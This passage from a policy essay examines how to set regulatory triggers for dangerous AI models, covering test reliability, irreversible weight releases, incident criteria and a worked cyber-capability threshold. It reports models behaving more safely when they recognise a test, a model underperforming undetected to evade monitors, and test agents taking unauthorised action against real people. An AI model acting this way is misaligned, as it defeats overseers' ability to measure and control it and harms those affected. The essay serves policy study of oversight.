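A model that recognises a test may behave more safely than it does in ordinary use. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found this pattern in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model with downloadable weights. The model acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes in which its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 percent of the others.

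If recognising the test caused the whole difference between the 24 and 39 percent unsafe rates, a model that recognised one test in five would show an unsafe rate of 36 percent (0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 39). A model that recognised every test would show 24 percent, although its rate in real use would still be 39 percent. The bias is therefore small until recognition becomes common. Recognition also may not be the cause of the difference, because an obviously dangerous task may both look like a test and make a model more careful. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of recognition on outcomes overall.

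Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence that awareness of being tested affects a model's behavior. Researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of fake or suspicious content. It then mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Reading a model's reasoning will not catch every case of this awareness, which Anthropic described in Claude Mythos 5 in 2026 as "significant, and not always verbalized". Testers also cannot correct for it by subtracting an average effect, because *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and found that the results were barely correlated.

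These findings mostly concern how a model behaves, whereas a capability threshold depends on what it can do. The greater danger for such a threshold is that a model might deliberately perform badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. This does not show that Astra hides abilities unprompted, and it still performed well enough for OpenAI to put it at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

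More realistic tests can help. Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built test runs that none of the models they tested could reliably tell from real use, though later models may be better at it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes an audit that limits what testers may claim when a model might have recognised the test. A law could likewise accept a high score as evidence of danger but require such an audit before accepting a low score as evidence of safety. This would catch more of the dangerous models but also delay more of the harmless ones.

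### Changes between tests, and releases that nobody can reverse

If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 2.4 times between tests six months apart, or fourfold if it doubles every three months. A model can also change while keeping the same name. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

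The capability may also appear inside a company before the public hears of the model. While developing Astra, OpenAI concluded that the model might reach the Critical level and paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards. A trigger can therefore operate before release if it covers training and internal use. But OpenAI itself decided to pause the work, and it had introduced its first stricter controls only after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

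Testing can itself cause harm. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that agents in a routine cyber test, run with internet access and with some safety filters turned off, took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A law that requires such tests must also require safe places to run them.

A company cannot recall weights that have been published or stolen. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that a company can postpone a dangerous model's release if its weights are secure, but a foreign power that has already stolen a copy can use it immediately. The best response is to place the trigger before the irreversible step and set a lower threshold for publishing weights than for offering a hosted service. As in the flood example, more false activations are justified when a missed one would do more harm. Researchers and small companies that rely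 on downloadable models would bear much of the burden.

### Few past disasters from which to set a threshold

If companies released 20 very capable models without a catastrophe, that record would still give little guidance on where to set a threshold. The chance of a catastrophe per release could be as high as 14 percent, because at that rate 20 safe releases in a row would happen about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

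Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds that other fields learned from failures over decades, which may not be an option for AI if its failures are severe and leave little time to respond. He also cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid a catastrophe. Although the players wanted to cooperate, cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold lay.

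But a long history is neither necessary nor sufficient for setting a good threshold. Engineers set the 72-hour limit for repairing a nuclear plant's diesel generator largely by judgement, while the World Bank had historical data and still chose conditions that excluded the next large Ebola epidemic. Near misses can also provide evidence before a disaster happens. Aviation authorities investigate them without assigning blame, and events like AISI's incident could inform a threshold for AI. An early threshold should be provisional, with a fixed review date.

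### Four proposals for preparing

Mengesha wants a public authority to keep a library of possible AI crises. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then find gaps before a crisis. For instance, a developer might rely on a cloud company to cut off an escaped model, while the cloud company planned to wait for a court order.

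Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. This would make their promises more credible, but someone would still have to prove that the trigger had been met. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations may file detailed plans without the means or intention to carry them out.

Gomez and colleagues start from incidents instead. Under their eight criteria, some events warrant an international response before anyone confirms harm, including the theft of model weights or a developer's loss of control. By contrast, California's SB 53 counts stolen weights as a critical incident only if death or bodily injury follows. The criteria also combine small incidents with the same cause. The researchers applied them to ten real or alleged incidents and found that five warranted international escalation, two warranted an alert and three warranted neither.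 This was a weak test because the same team designed the criteria and judged the cases.

Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trigger that responded to any such harm would always be active. Gomez and colleagues would respond only to an abnormal rise, as banks do with fraud losses, but regulators would first need agreed definitions and years of comparable data.

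In their work on planning by response capability, Mengesha and colleagues ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises. Their ratings are preliminary, covering 13 of 65 abilities so far, with at most two raters for each. All but one of the 13 appeared to need advance preparation. Some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any. The method deliberately sets no triggers, but it would still be useful to anyone writing one, because a power to order a shutdown is of no use if no agency knows how to carry it out.

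Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality" would have governments spend heavily on information and expertise before they restrict AI. They propose reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protection, better security and faster hiring. They also want agencies to define which models a law covers, so that the definition can change as the technology does. California's vetoed bill SB 1047, for example, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base version apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run.

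Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out wider emergency powers because a government could use them to punish opponents, and they cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But the Commerce Department issued its June order, two months after their essay, without needing a purpose-built power. Winter and Bullock could fairly reply that better-informed officials might have found a narrower remedy, and that a broader power would have been more dangerous if the same officials had held it. A narrow power with a published test and a time limit would partly address each concern.

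### A worked trigger

Suppose Congress wants to delay the release of any model that can break into well-defended computer networks on its own. The law might settle the five elements like this:

- **Indicator:** the share of 160 secret attack exercises that the model completes without human help. Government testers use a version that does not refuse, and raise the token allowance until the score levels off.
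- **Threshold:** 50 percent, with an early-warning level at 25 percent.
- **Decision:** the head of the testing agency decides within ten days of the result. If no decision comes, the consequence takes effect automatically.
- **Consequence:** the developer may not release the model until its safeguards pass an independent test. Staff may still use it for security work.
- **Ending:** the hold ends when the safeguards pass. Otherwise it expires after 60 days, unless a judge extends it on fresh evidence.

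In March a developer reports a score of 18 percent, using a small token allowance. The agency repeats the test with a larger allowance and gets 31 percent. That exceeds the early-warning level, so the developer must strengthen security for the model's weights, and the agency starts testing it every month. In May the score reaches 54 percent, and on the eighth day the agency's head orders a hold. The safeguards fail their first test and pass a second one five weeks later, after which the developer releases the model.

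| Feature | Failure it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Early-warning level | Late activation | Monthly tests of models that may never become dangerous |
| Independent measurement | Missed activation after a weak or biased company test | Expert staff, computing power and access to company secrets |
| Ten-day deadline | Missed or late activation through hesitation | More false activations when the evidence is unclear |
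| 60-day expiry | Lingering activation | The hold may lapse while the danger remains |

Chance also causes errors. A model that would complete 45 percent of such exercises in the long run has about a 12 percent chance of scoring 50 percent or more on a set of 160, if the exercises are independent. With only 40 exercises, the chance is about 32 percent. A larger set therefore prevents some false activations, but experts have to write the extra exercises and replace any that leak.

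A hold on publishing a model's weights needs a stricter rule for when it ends. Users can remove the safeguards from their own copies, and nobody can reverse the release, so a hold that expired automatically would only delay the danger. The law could instead require the agency to approve publication of the weights of any model above the threshold. But without automatic expiry, an official could keep a harmless model private indefinitely by never approving its release.
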